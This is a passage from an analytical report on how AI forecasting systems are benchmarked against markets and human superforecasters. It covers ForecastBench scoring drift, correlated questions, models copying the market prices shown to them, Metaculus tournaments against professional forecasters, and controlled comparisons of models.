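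Anyone plotting AI progress from ForecastBench should therefore use adjusted scores without the anchor, or compare forecasters only on the same date. Epoch AI takes its ForecastBench figures from the public leaderboard, so a series built from successive updates could contain the same drift. The leaderboard's data file is also easy to misread, because it contains Brier scores up to 4 March 2026 and Brier Index values afterwards, under the same column names.

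### Many questions about one event

Comparisons also go wrong when they treat related questions as independent evidence. In 2024, Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular type of mpox before 2025. The answers depended largely on how widely the virus spread, so a forecaster who guessed that correctly could do well on nearly all 15.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If the results on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, they provide about as much evidence as

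n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 mpox questions would count as about two. Even a weak correlation matters in a large test. A hundred questions with an average correlation of 0.1 provide only as much evidence as nine independent ones.

Metaculus responded by giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Three related questions get 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. A set of 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship has a total weight of roughly six. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can measure exactly how related two questions are.

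The weights changed the rankings when Metaculus first applied them, in September 2024. One of its own bots had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Counting them as 1.5 questions instead of three helped move the bot from 13th place to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Its original rank was not very informative if such a modest change in the weights could move it 18 places.

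ForecastBench scores each dataset question on several dates, so 200 dataset questions produced 591 results in Murphy's backtest. These results are not 591 independent tests, because a share price that jumps in the first week will often still be higher after a month. A single stock market crash could also decide dozens of questions about different companies.

### How a bold guess can top the table

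When questions are related, a forecaster can win by gambling. In the election example from the section on backtests, a forecaster who bet on one party beat an honest forecaster half the time, despite doing worse on average.

The honest forecaster is less likely to finish first when there are more entries. Suppose some entries bet on one party and others on its rival. Whichever party wins, the entries that backed it will beat the honest forecaster, who therefore can't finish first. The top entry will look much more skilled than it is, which Paleka and colleagues call a "winner's curse".

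Some people gamble this way on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who "tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They don't know whether AI forecasters use similar strategies, but an AI system can benefit without gambling deliberately. Different models' forecasts lean in different directions, and a table with hundreds of entries will usually include some that happened to lean the right way.

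Luck can also decide a large contest even when no contestant gambles. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) explains that the more accurate of two forecasters will probably get the better score over 100 or so events, but the winner of a tournament with many contestants is often not one of the most accurate.

Testing on several dates, each with its own big uncertain event, makes gambling much less effective. Over four dates with four unrelated elections, the gambler in the election example has to guess all four correctly to come out ahead, a chance of one in 16. (One wrong guess costs as much as three correct guesses gain, so three out of four give a tie.)

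ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds provide some of this protection, though rounds close together often involve the same wars and elections. The superforecasters' result has less, because they made all their forecasts in a single round, less than four months before an American presidential election. If most of them shared a strong view about the winner, it could have affected their scores on many political questions. Taking the median would have removed the boldest individual guesses, but not a view most of the panel held.

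### How stable the rankings are

The institute's stability analysis measured how much the rankings change as more questions resolve. According to *The copier line*, agreement between market rankings levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days, where 1 means an identical order. Vaticinus Research got a similar figure by a different method. It repeatedly split the questions in each round into two random halves and ranked the models on each half. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.87.

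Even with the high overall agreement in these figures, the top quarter keeps only about 70% of its members. Some very weak entries finish near the bottom whichever questions are used, which raises the overall agreement. The leading systems have such similar scores that a few surprising outcomes can reorder them. A ranking can therefore be good at separating strong models from weak ones and still be unreliable about which of two leading systems is better.

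The split-half test probably also overstates how well a ranking would hold up in a later round. Both halves come from the same date, so an entry that guesses correctly about one major event can benefit in both. Distinguishing skill from luck would require a round with different events.

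## Forecasts made with a market price in view

A stable ranking can still reward something other than forecasting skill. On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, every market question comes with the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, expressed as a probability. That price comes largely from people who researched the question and staked money or reputation on their answers, so a model that repeats it gets credit for their judgement.

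The best-known case is GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that it still led all other models, including several newer ones, on market questions in October. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

The correlation alone is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because prices range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and any sensible forecaster will mostly agree with them about which events are likely. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points and a forecaster's answers differ from them at random by about 4 points, the correlation is still 0.993. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying.

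Showing models the market price also slows their measured improvement. With prices in their prompts, the best models improved on market questions by 0.015 Brier points a year. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models get no prices, Bastani and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.036 a year. A weak model that copies the price scores well, which leaves later models less room to improve on its score.

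### Why copying scores well

Copying the market price produces good forecasts because the prices are accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some of the most important areas.

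Suppose an event has an 80% chance, the market price is 77%, and a model working alone would forecast 65%. The model's avoidable error is (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, and the price's is (0.77 − 0.80)² = 0.0009. The model can therefore remove 96% of its avoidable error by copying the price.

In the first round of ForecastBench, including the market price in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* ranks 130 combinations of model and prompt on that round's market questions. Fourteen of the top 15 had the price in the prompt. The top combination, which used a version of GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.100, worse than the 0.069 scored by the market price alone.

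Bastani and colleagues point out that a model with web access could do better than copying the shown price by looking up a newer one. *The copier line* compares the two prices on 3,175 questions. The shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767. Looking up the newer price therefore improves the score by about 0.008, or half a year of progress on market questions, without any better reasoning.

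### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price shown and once without it. *The copier line* compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Showing the price improved the score in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.66 points on the Brier Index.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
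| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.93 |
| Price on the due date, submitted unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The models did little better than someone who always says 50% when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by repeating it, so their changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate overall.

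The score for copying the shown price depends on the anchor, which was 0.0769 in August. The shown price was worse than the due-date price by 0.0076 Brier points, and adding that to the anchor gives 0.0845. Copying the shown price would therefore score (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.93. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

The evidence that seeing the market price improves forecasts is stronger than the evidence for how much it improves them. Across 46 matched pairs from 17 models in the first round, Vaticinus Research found that the price typically improved the Brier score by 0.033. The difference between 51.5 and 68.1 in the table corresponds to about 0.13, four times as much. The two analyses cover different models and rounds, which may explain part of the gap.

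### Testing 527 entries against the market

After correcting for the number of tests, *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing significantly better.

With so many entries, a few could beat the market by luck. The correction aims to keep these lucky entries to about 5% of those declared better than the market. For one entry to qualify on its own, its p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.0001. For two to qualify together, both p-values must be below twice that limit, and so on.

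Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, both well above the limit. Cassi's system would still have failed if the correction had counted only the 90 entries that might plausibly match the market, because the limit would then have been about 0.0006. The test is so strict that either could have failed it and still been more accurate than the market price.

The limit is much looser when hundreds of entries qualify. For the 442 entries that did worse, it was 442 × 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.042. Without the correction, *The copier line* used a stricter limit of 0.025, so it found slightly fewer entries, 437.

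*The copier line* found that no entry beat the market, but its significance test could not have detected just one or two superior forecasters, however good they were. It estimated p-values by redrawing each entry's questions at random 2,000 times, so the lowest p-value it could get was 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum before any could pass.

Some of the 442 losing entries may have lost only because the price they were given was old. *The copier line* opens by describing these entries as worse than the price they were given, but its test compared them with the due-date price, which was not in the prompts. An entry that copied the shown price exactly would have finished about 0.008 points behind the due-date price. Over thousands of questions, that gap could be enough to count as significantly worse.

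### Similar forecasts are not proof of copying

Several leading entries make forecasts close to market prices. Among the top 30, an anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. They may have copied the price they were shown, looked up a live one or reached similar answers through their own research. Their developers haven't published their prompts, so outsiders can't tell which. On the many questions priced near 0% or 100%, even independent forecasters would give almost the same answer as the market.

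Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices "with extra steps". The Forecasting Research Institute had not discussed copying in its parity announcement that month. Cassi's system does reconsider forecasts that are far from the market price. But it scored higher than even the market price on the due date, so copying alone can't explain its result, although the difference might be luck.

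The 2024 human panel also saw prices on all 90 of its market questions. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved towards a crowd forecast that was more confident than their own. The comparison between people and AI is fair in this respect, but neither score measures independent judgement.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the test went back to November 2024 and included controls to keep later information from the AI.

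The AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations suggest this was because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

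Superforecasters had done better than the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found them ahead of futures markets in 2023, 2024 and much of 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* puts their average advantage at 30% for 2024–2025. Before the rate cut of September 2025, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's briefly fell below 90%.

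That example is weak evidence of better judgement. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study of the prediction market's success on these decisions. If the market's favourite always wins, anyone more confident in the favourite than the market is will beat it. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% reduces the squared error from 0.0064 to zero, and a program that rounded every favourite up to 100% would gain just as much. The first time a favourite lost, that program's squared error would be 1. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the July test covered only about 14.

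Good Judgment's account of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is more persuasive. Futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's rate rises. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that takes its probabilities from market trackers would have repeated the market's mistake. But this is only one episode, reported by a company that sells human forecasts.

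### Trading profits

Measuring profit seems to avoid the problem of forecasters copying the market price, because someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. In mid-2026, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the whole market rose or fell. Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten post that July that he believed them, though he said the stock market result could be luck.

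Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi result, if the figures are right. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance (about one in 57,000) of turning $35 into $2 million. A 25% gain is much easier to get by chance. A gambler willing to lose everything can reach it 80% of the time with fair bets, since 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

However, a large profit doesn't have to come from forecasting. The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* is an interview with Dan Schwarz, the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch. Schwarz says that the AI systems making money on Polymarket mostly use other methods:

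- **Market-making:** offering to both buy and sell, and earning the difference between the two prices.
- **Arbitrage:** exploiting price differences. If one site sells "yes" for 48 cents and another sells "no" on the same event for 49 cents, a bot can pay 97 cents for a certain dollar.
- **Trading on news:** reacting to a report before other traders do.

A forecaster of ordinary skill can also get rich through speed and patience. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out how to bet on it, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week.

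The winners who speak to journalists are also a selected sample. A founder whose bot lost money has little reason to describe it at a conference, and Schwarz expects that a hedge fund with a successful method would keep it secret. The known cases leave out many failures and perhaps some of the best successes, so nobody can calculate an average return from them.

FutureSearch's record is more useful because the company published its stock rankings in August 2025, before the results were known. Schwarz says the portfolio looked extremely good ten months later, but notes that this tests a method from 2025 rather than the company's current one. FutureSearch has also published hundreds of prediction-market trades. Its profits on them have fluctuated wildly, and Schwarz considers the sample too small to draw much of a conclusion from.

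Profits would be a poor measure of progress even with complete records. The Kalshi founder told Alexander that the feat couldn't be repeated, because the AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. As traders' AI systems improve, prices should become more accurate and each system's profits may fall. The prices shown on ForecastBench will then reflect more AI judgement alongside human judgement.

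### Separating skill from prices

The simplest solution is to withhold the price, as the Baseline leaderboard does. This works for a model without web access. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could search for market prices without being told to, so organisers would also have to block market sites and news stories that include the odds.

A test could instead collect two forecasts, one before the system sees the market price and one after. The first would measure the system's own skill, and the second would show whether it can combine its research with the price. ForecastBench's paired runs already do something similar for the models it tests itself, but not for outside entries such as Cassi's.

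*The copier line* recommends marking on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, so that readers can see which entries improve on it. Small improvements can be worth noticing. In the sports example from Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a model that knew the teams' win-loss records was 0.8 percentage points better than one that knew only which team was at home, and the prediction market was just another 0.4 points better.

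Vaticinus Research proposes measuring how much information a forecaster adds to the market price. The method first fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone. It then adds the forecaster's probability as a second input and measures how much more probability the formula gives to the actual outcomes. A forecaster that only copies the price adds nothing by this measure, even if its Brier score is good.

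Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, leading models raised that probability by only about 0.1% on average, with no sign of improvement over time. Superforecasters raised it by about 10% in July 2024. On the 56 market questions that both groups answered, superforecasters raised it by about 9%, while the models lowered it slightly.

These results suggest that better scores on market questions have mostly come from following the market more closely. But the human figure comes from 23 people in one round, and the 95% confidence interval for their advantage on the shared questions runs from almost nothing to about 19%. Some of that advantage may come from correcting known biases in prices rather than from knowing more about the events. Systems from outside teams, many with research tools, added about 0.4%, but nearly all of that depended on a single round. Vaticinus Research published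 the analysis two weeks before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions.

The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models and doesn't penalise overconfidence, so it would have to be reported alongside the Brier score.

When forecasts and market prices are recorded at the same moment, neither has the advantage of newer information. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared them this way for 16 elections on the day before the vote. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. About three quarters of the gap came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where superforecasters gave the winning Democrats better chances than the market did. A single correct view about the national mood could explain all three, so this design also needs many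 unrelated events.

Organisers can also use questions that no market has priced and hide human forecasts until the AI systems have answered. Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts this way in the contests that Wilson analyses.

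## Metaculus tournaments against professional forecasters

In Metaculus's tournaments, the Pros and the bots answer the same new questions each season, so comparing them requires neither a difficulty adjustment nor human forecasts from 2024. The main weakness is that the two groups share only about 100 questions a season, which is too few to detect a small gap between them.

### How a tournament works

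The series began in July 2024 with yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 24 hours. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024), Metaculus named the format "spot forecasting" because only each entrant's final forecast counts. By spring 2026, a new question appeared every two hours, and bots had 90 minutes to answer it.

Metaculus's staff write the questions by hand and try to avoid any with a close match on another forecasting site or in financial markets, because a bot could answer those by copying. Since early 2025 they have also included multiple-choice and numerical questions. For a numerical question on the average US petrol price in April 2026, forecasters had to spread their probability over the whole range of possible prices.

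Metaculus chooses the Pros for their track records and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus then treats each side as a team, whose forecast on yes-or-no questions is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team is made up of the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros don't answer (198 scored questions in spring 2026). Picking the ten that did best on the Pros' questions would partly mean picking the luckiest. Metaculus compares the two teams on the questions that both answered.

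### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, rather than by squared error. If a question resolves "yes", a forecaster's head-to-head score against a rival is

100 × ln(forecaster's probability ÷ rival's probability).

If the question resolves "no", the formula uses both forecasters' probabilities of "no". A forecaster's peer score is the average of their head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. In this invented example, three people forecast an event that then happens.

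| | Forecast | Against Ana | Against Ben | Against Carla | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | – | +28.8 | +69.3 | +49.0 |
| Ben | 60% | −28.8 | – | +40.5 | +5.9 |
| Carla | 40% | −69.3 | −40.5 | – | −54.9 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they can only show progress relative to the other entrants.

Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more heavily than Brier scores. If the Pros forecast 50%, the bots forecast 1% and the event happens, the bots score −391. With 99 questions, that one forecast would lower their average by almost four points.

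The largest gaps between the top bot and the Pros in the last quarter of 2024 favored the Pros on some questions and the bot on others. One question was whether Miami's lowest temperature in December would stay at or above the highest in Anchorage, Alaska. The Pros gave this an 86% chance and the bot gave it 12%. It did, and the bot scored −196.9. The same bot gave Nvidia a 3% chance of ending the year as the world's most valuable company. According to Metaculus, the bot wrote in its comments that Nvidia was worth $1.2 trillion, when it was worth $3.6 trillion. The Pros, who had the right figure, gave Nvidia a 72% chance. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124.3 points from a forecast based on the wrong figure.

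Comparing bots and Pros on the same questions removes most of the effect of question difficulty. Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete confidence in the right answer. The bots' baseline score fell from 62 to 29 between the first two seasons because Metaculus deliberately asked more uncertain questions, but their head-to-head score against the Pros hardly changed.

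### The results so far

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a Pro comparison. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent error on a 50-50 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 22 points |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 20 points |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 points |
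| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 29 points |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 8 points |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) | 4 points |

The last column converts each score into equivalent bot forecasts. It assumes that every event has a 50% chance, the Pros always forecast 50%, and the bots miss by the same amount each time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A score of −8.9 then corresponds to forecasts of 30% or 70%, an example that Metaculus also uses. The spring 2026 score corresponds to forecasts of 42% or 58%.

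The Pros can also improve from one season to the next, partly by using AI. If they and the bots improve equally, the series will be flat.

### Why four seasons showed no improvement

AI models improved considerably between July 2024 and June 2025, yet the bot team's last two scores in that period were its worst. The simplest explanation is random error. Metaculus points out that the bots' true level might have been −15 throughout, since that value is inside all four confidence intervals. The combined intervals for the first and fourth seasons are consistent with a true change of anything from about 22 points worse to 5 points better.

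The types of question also changed. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did especially badly on the multiple-choice questions added later. Wilson and Bash found that in the first quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions, compared with −9.8 on yes-or-no questions and −8.7 on numerical ones. But this explains only part of why the scores didn't improve. On yes-or-no questions alone, the team scored −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8 over the four seasons, which also shows no progress.

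The Pros may have improved too. They had a year to practise together and access to better AI tools. The ones Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped more than the tools.

Many bot makers did not use the best available models. In early 2025, most avoided OpenAI's o1 because of its cost, and a simple bot that Metaculus ran on o1 won the bot tournament. The next quarter, most avoided o3 for the same reason, and Metaculus's o3 bot came second. A team chosen from such entrants would lag some months behind the best models.

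Other evidence suggests that the bots did improve. Metaculus kept a bot running on GPT-4o in all four seasons, and it placed 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its skill stayed constant, the other bots must have overtaken it. But it is an imperfect control, because Metaculus changed its news source and parts of its prompt, and GPT-4o's training data was going out of date. New entrants also start with zero points, so a bot with a negative total drops in the ranking whenever more join.

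In late 2024, unlike in other seasons, the team had only one bot, pgodzinai, because the selection rule found that adding others made the forecasts worse on the separate set of questions. The −8.9 therefore compares one bot with the median of ten people.

Both sides were well calibrated that season, but the Pros were much better at telling which events would happen. On average, their forecasts were 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. Metaculus thought the bot's reasoning was generally sound and that the Pros were better at finding information, as in the Nvidia case.

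### Why the gap then closed

The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 looks sudden partly because Metaculus's series has no Pro comparison for autumn 2025, although Metaculus held a bot tournament that season. About nine months passed between the midpoints of the two measurements, and the bots may have improved steadily throughout.

The change is too large to be luck alone, since combining the two intervals gives an improvement of between about 9 and 28 points. The true improvement was probably towards the lower end of that range, because the bots may have been unlucky in the starting season. The first four scores have a precision-weighted average of −14.9, and using that as the starting point would make the improvement about 14 points rather than 19.

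The mix of questions changed again, but this had little effect on the bots' score. Multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, fell from 17 of the 93 shared questions to 9 of 99. If the bots had kept their 2025 scores on each type, the new mix would have raised their overall score only from −20.03 to −18.7. They improved on all three types and beat the Pros on numerical questions with a score of 3.47, although the sample was small.

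By spring 2026, leading bot makers had stopped economising on models. The ten best-placed respondents to a survey of bot makers all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. The programs around the models had also improved (see the next section).

The confidence interval also narrowed, from about 8.6 points either way to 3.6, on nearly the same number of questions, because the standard deviation of the scores across questions fell from about 42 to 18. Big disagreements between the two teams became rarer, as one would expect if the bots had learned to find the same information as the Pros.

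However, the gap between the teams would also shrink if the questions had become easier, even if the bots were no better, because competent forecasters seldom disagree about near-certain events. The share of yes-or-no questions that resolved "no" fell from 80% in the April–June 2025 tournament to 67% in spring 2026, so always leaning towards "no" had become a less reliable strategy. As a rough check, this suggests that the questions had not become easier. The Pros' forecasts may also have moved closer to the bots' because both were using similar AI tools.

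### How many questions it would take

The two latest results can't show which team is better. The spring interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the usual multiplier for a sample of this size, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.2 for the scores on individual questions.

Suppose the Pros are truly one point better, and Metaculus wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The gap then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and a further 0.84 ensures that the result clears the threshold four times out of five. With n questions, that means

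2.8 × 18.2 ÷ √n = 1, so n = (2.8 × 18.2)² ≈ 2,600.

Collecting about 2,600 questions would take almost nine years at about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, and the bots at the end would have little in common with those at the start. About 1,300 questions would give a confidence interval of one point either way, but would detect a one-point gap only about half the time. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, and the totals would have to be higher if some depend on the same events.

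With 99 questions, the smallest gap that Metaculus can detect this reliably is about five points. That was enough to establish the Pros' large leads in early 2025 but is too coarse now. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but even less certain, since its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2. The change between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.784 according to Wilson.

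Across the two seasons combined, the bots trailed the Pros by about 1.0 point, with an interval from 4.1 points behind to 2.1 points ahead. A four-point deficit is equivalent to being off by 14 percentage points on every event whose true probability is 50%.

The second season shows why a statistically insignificant difference should not be treated as equality. The Pros' lead of 8.9 points was not significant that season either (p = 0.079), but they clearly won the next two. One reader of Metaculus's report on the second season admitted first taking "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were almost as good.

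### Winning more often without scoring better

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions in spring 2026. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Yet the average scores were nearly level, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

This can happen when one side makes more extreme forecasts. Suppose the Pros give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the bots score −5.4, and if it does, they score +69.3. When the true probability is about 7%, the two sides do equally well on average, but the Pros win 93% of the time.

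The Pros made more extreme forecasts in late 2024, when the lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the lowest fifth of pgodzinai's averaged 7%. If that was still true in 2026, it could explain the uneven split. Counting wins is therefore a poor substitute for the average score.

### Level teams, unequal individuals

In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros individually ranked above every bot, even though the teams were nearly tied. This is probably because combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros.

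Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Three bots say 50%, 70% and 90%, and three Pros say 65%, 70% and 75%, so both medians are right. If the members of each group take turns being too low, right and too high on a series of such questions, each bot will average −7.9 against a perfect forecaster and each Pro will average −0.4. The two groups' medians are therefore equally accurate even though each Pro is a far better forecaster than each bot.

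The real results fit this pattern. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had less to gain from taking the median of their forecasts because they had already read one another's forecasts and arguments.

Adding more bots to the team eventually made it worse, because some were weak and many probably made the same mistakes. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Only a small group of top bots has therefore caught up with professionals.

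The individual table also exaggerates the Pros' advantage. It ranks entrants by their total peer score, so a bot loses ground whenever it misses a question. GreeneiBot2, the highest-placed bot, averaged 20.49 points on 94 questions, while the Pro just above it averaged 20.57 on 98. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had an average that would have put it among the top five, but it answered only 71 questions and came 15th. (Its average is also less certain for the same reason.)

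All ten Pros ranked above every bot in both 2025 comparisons, nine did in spring 2026, and four did that summer. Some of this apparent rapid progress may be luck, because the number of bots rose from 45 to 274 over the same period, making it more likely that at least one would score well by chance. The team scores are therefore better evidence of progress.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have had more striking results in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. A bot called laertes was first with 660.6 points, and the best human had 620.6. De Neufville likens these to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

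Unlike the tournaments against the Pros, the Cup lets entrants revise their forecasts while a question is open, and it averages their peer scores over the question's whole lifetime. This rewards forecasting early and reacting quickly to news, skills that the tournaments against the Pros don't test. The format suits bots, which can check every question each day without getting tired.

Entrants also choose how many questions to answer, and the ranking adds up their scores. Someone who averages 20 points on 15 questions finishes with 300 points, behind someone who averages 10 points on 40 questions and finishes with 400. A better forecaster with little time may therefore lose to a bot that answers every question.

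A high rank among all entrants can mean little for the same reason. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple Metaculus bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) also ranks it 33rd of the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the lower half of that group.

Copying is easier in the Cup as well. Once Metaculus reveals the community forecast, which combines everyone's answers, any entrant can move towards it. Treated as a single forecaster, the community forecast has ranked in the top ten on Metaculus's site-wide leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. There is no evidence that the leading bots relied on it, but the Cup doesn't separate their own judgement from the crowd's, which the tournaments against the Pros try to do. The August standings were also provisional because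 the Cup was still running.

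## Separating better models from better tools and fresher information

Each bot that competes with Metaculus's Pros is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that searches for news, runs several forecasts and combines them. A bot's score can rise because its developer found a better search engine, used more computation per question or corrected the model's overconfidence with a formula. It can also rise because a newer model has more recent training data, or because someone trained the model specifically to forecast.

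The cause of an improvement in forecasting matters to anyone who treats the trend as a sign of general AI progress, because a better news service won't help a model write software. It hardly matters to people who just want good forecasts. The distinction between better models and better tools isn't always clear, because a model that has become better at deciding what to search for has gained a general ability, even if the gain appears only when it has a search tool.

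### One prompt for every model

Metaculus has been running the longest controlled comparison. Since 2024, it has given dozens of models nearly the same instructions. Each bot gets a summary of recent news, usually from a service called AskNews, and a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It forecasts five times, and the bot submits the combined result.

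In late 2024, Metaculus tested the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in June and October. The June version averaged −9.9 peer points against the other bots and the October version averaged 3.6, so changing only the model can make a large difference.

Metaculus combines such comparisons into a skill score on which GPT-4o is set to zero. A mid-2026 version of the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gave GPT-5.1 a score of 16.07 at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 came out 18 months after GPT-4o, so the score rose by about 0.9 points a month. Metaculus (2026) gives the same rate for the best models in general.

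That rate describes models that set records, and many new models don't. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 65 of its own bots against one another. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
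| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.47 | 3.68 to 9.26 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.56 | 1.33 to 7.79 |

GPT-5.2 came out about eight months after o3. At 0.9 points a month, it should have been about seven points ahead, but even at high effort it led by only 0.16. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for that gap runs from about −4.6 to 5, so chance probably doesn't explain why the lead fell so far short of seven points.

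The table also shows the effect of extra computation. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and high reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher at high effort. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 6.8 points, or more than seven months of progress at the usual rate. The true benefit is probably smaller, since on the mid-2026 leaderboard high effort added only 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 and nothing for GPT-5.

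### What a fixed prompt can't show

A fixed prompt keeps the instructions and the number of forecasts the same. It doesn't control for the age of a model's training data, and AskNews may have improved since 2024. Metaculus also had to change the prompt in early 2025 to allow numerical and multiple-choice questions.

The prompt may suit some models better than others, but the evidence is inconsistent. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt scored 6.84, slightly more than standard GPT-5.2. But the previous autumn, according to Metaculus, GPT-4.1 scored 2.76 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one.

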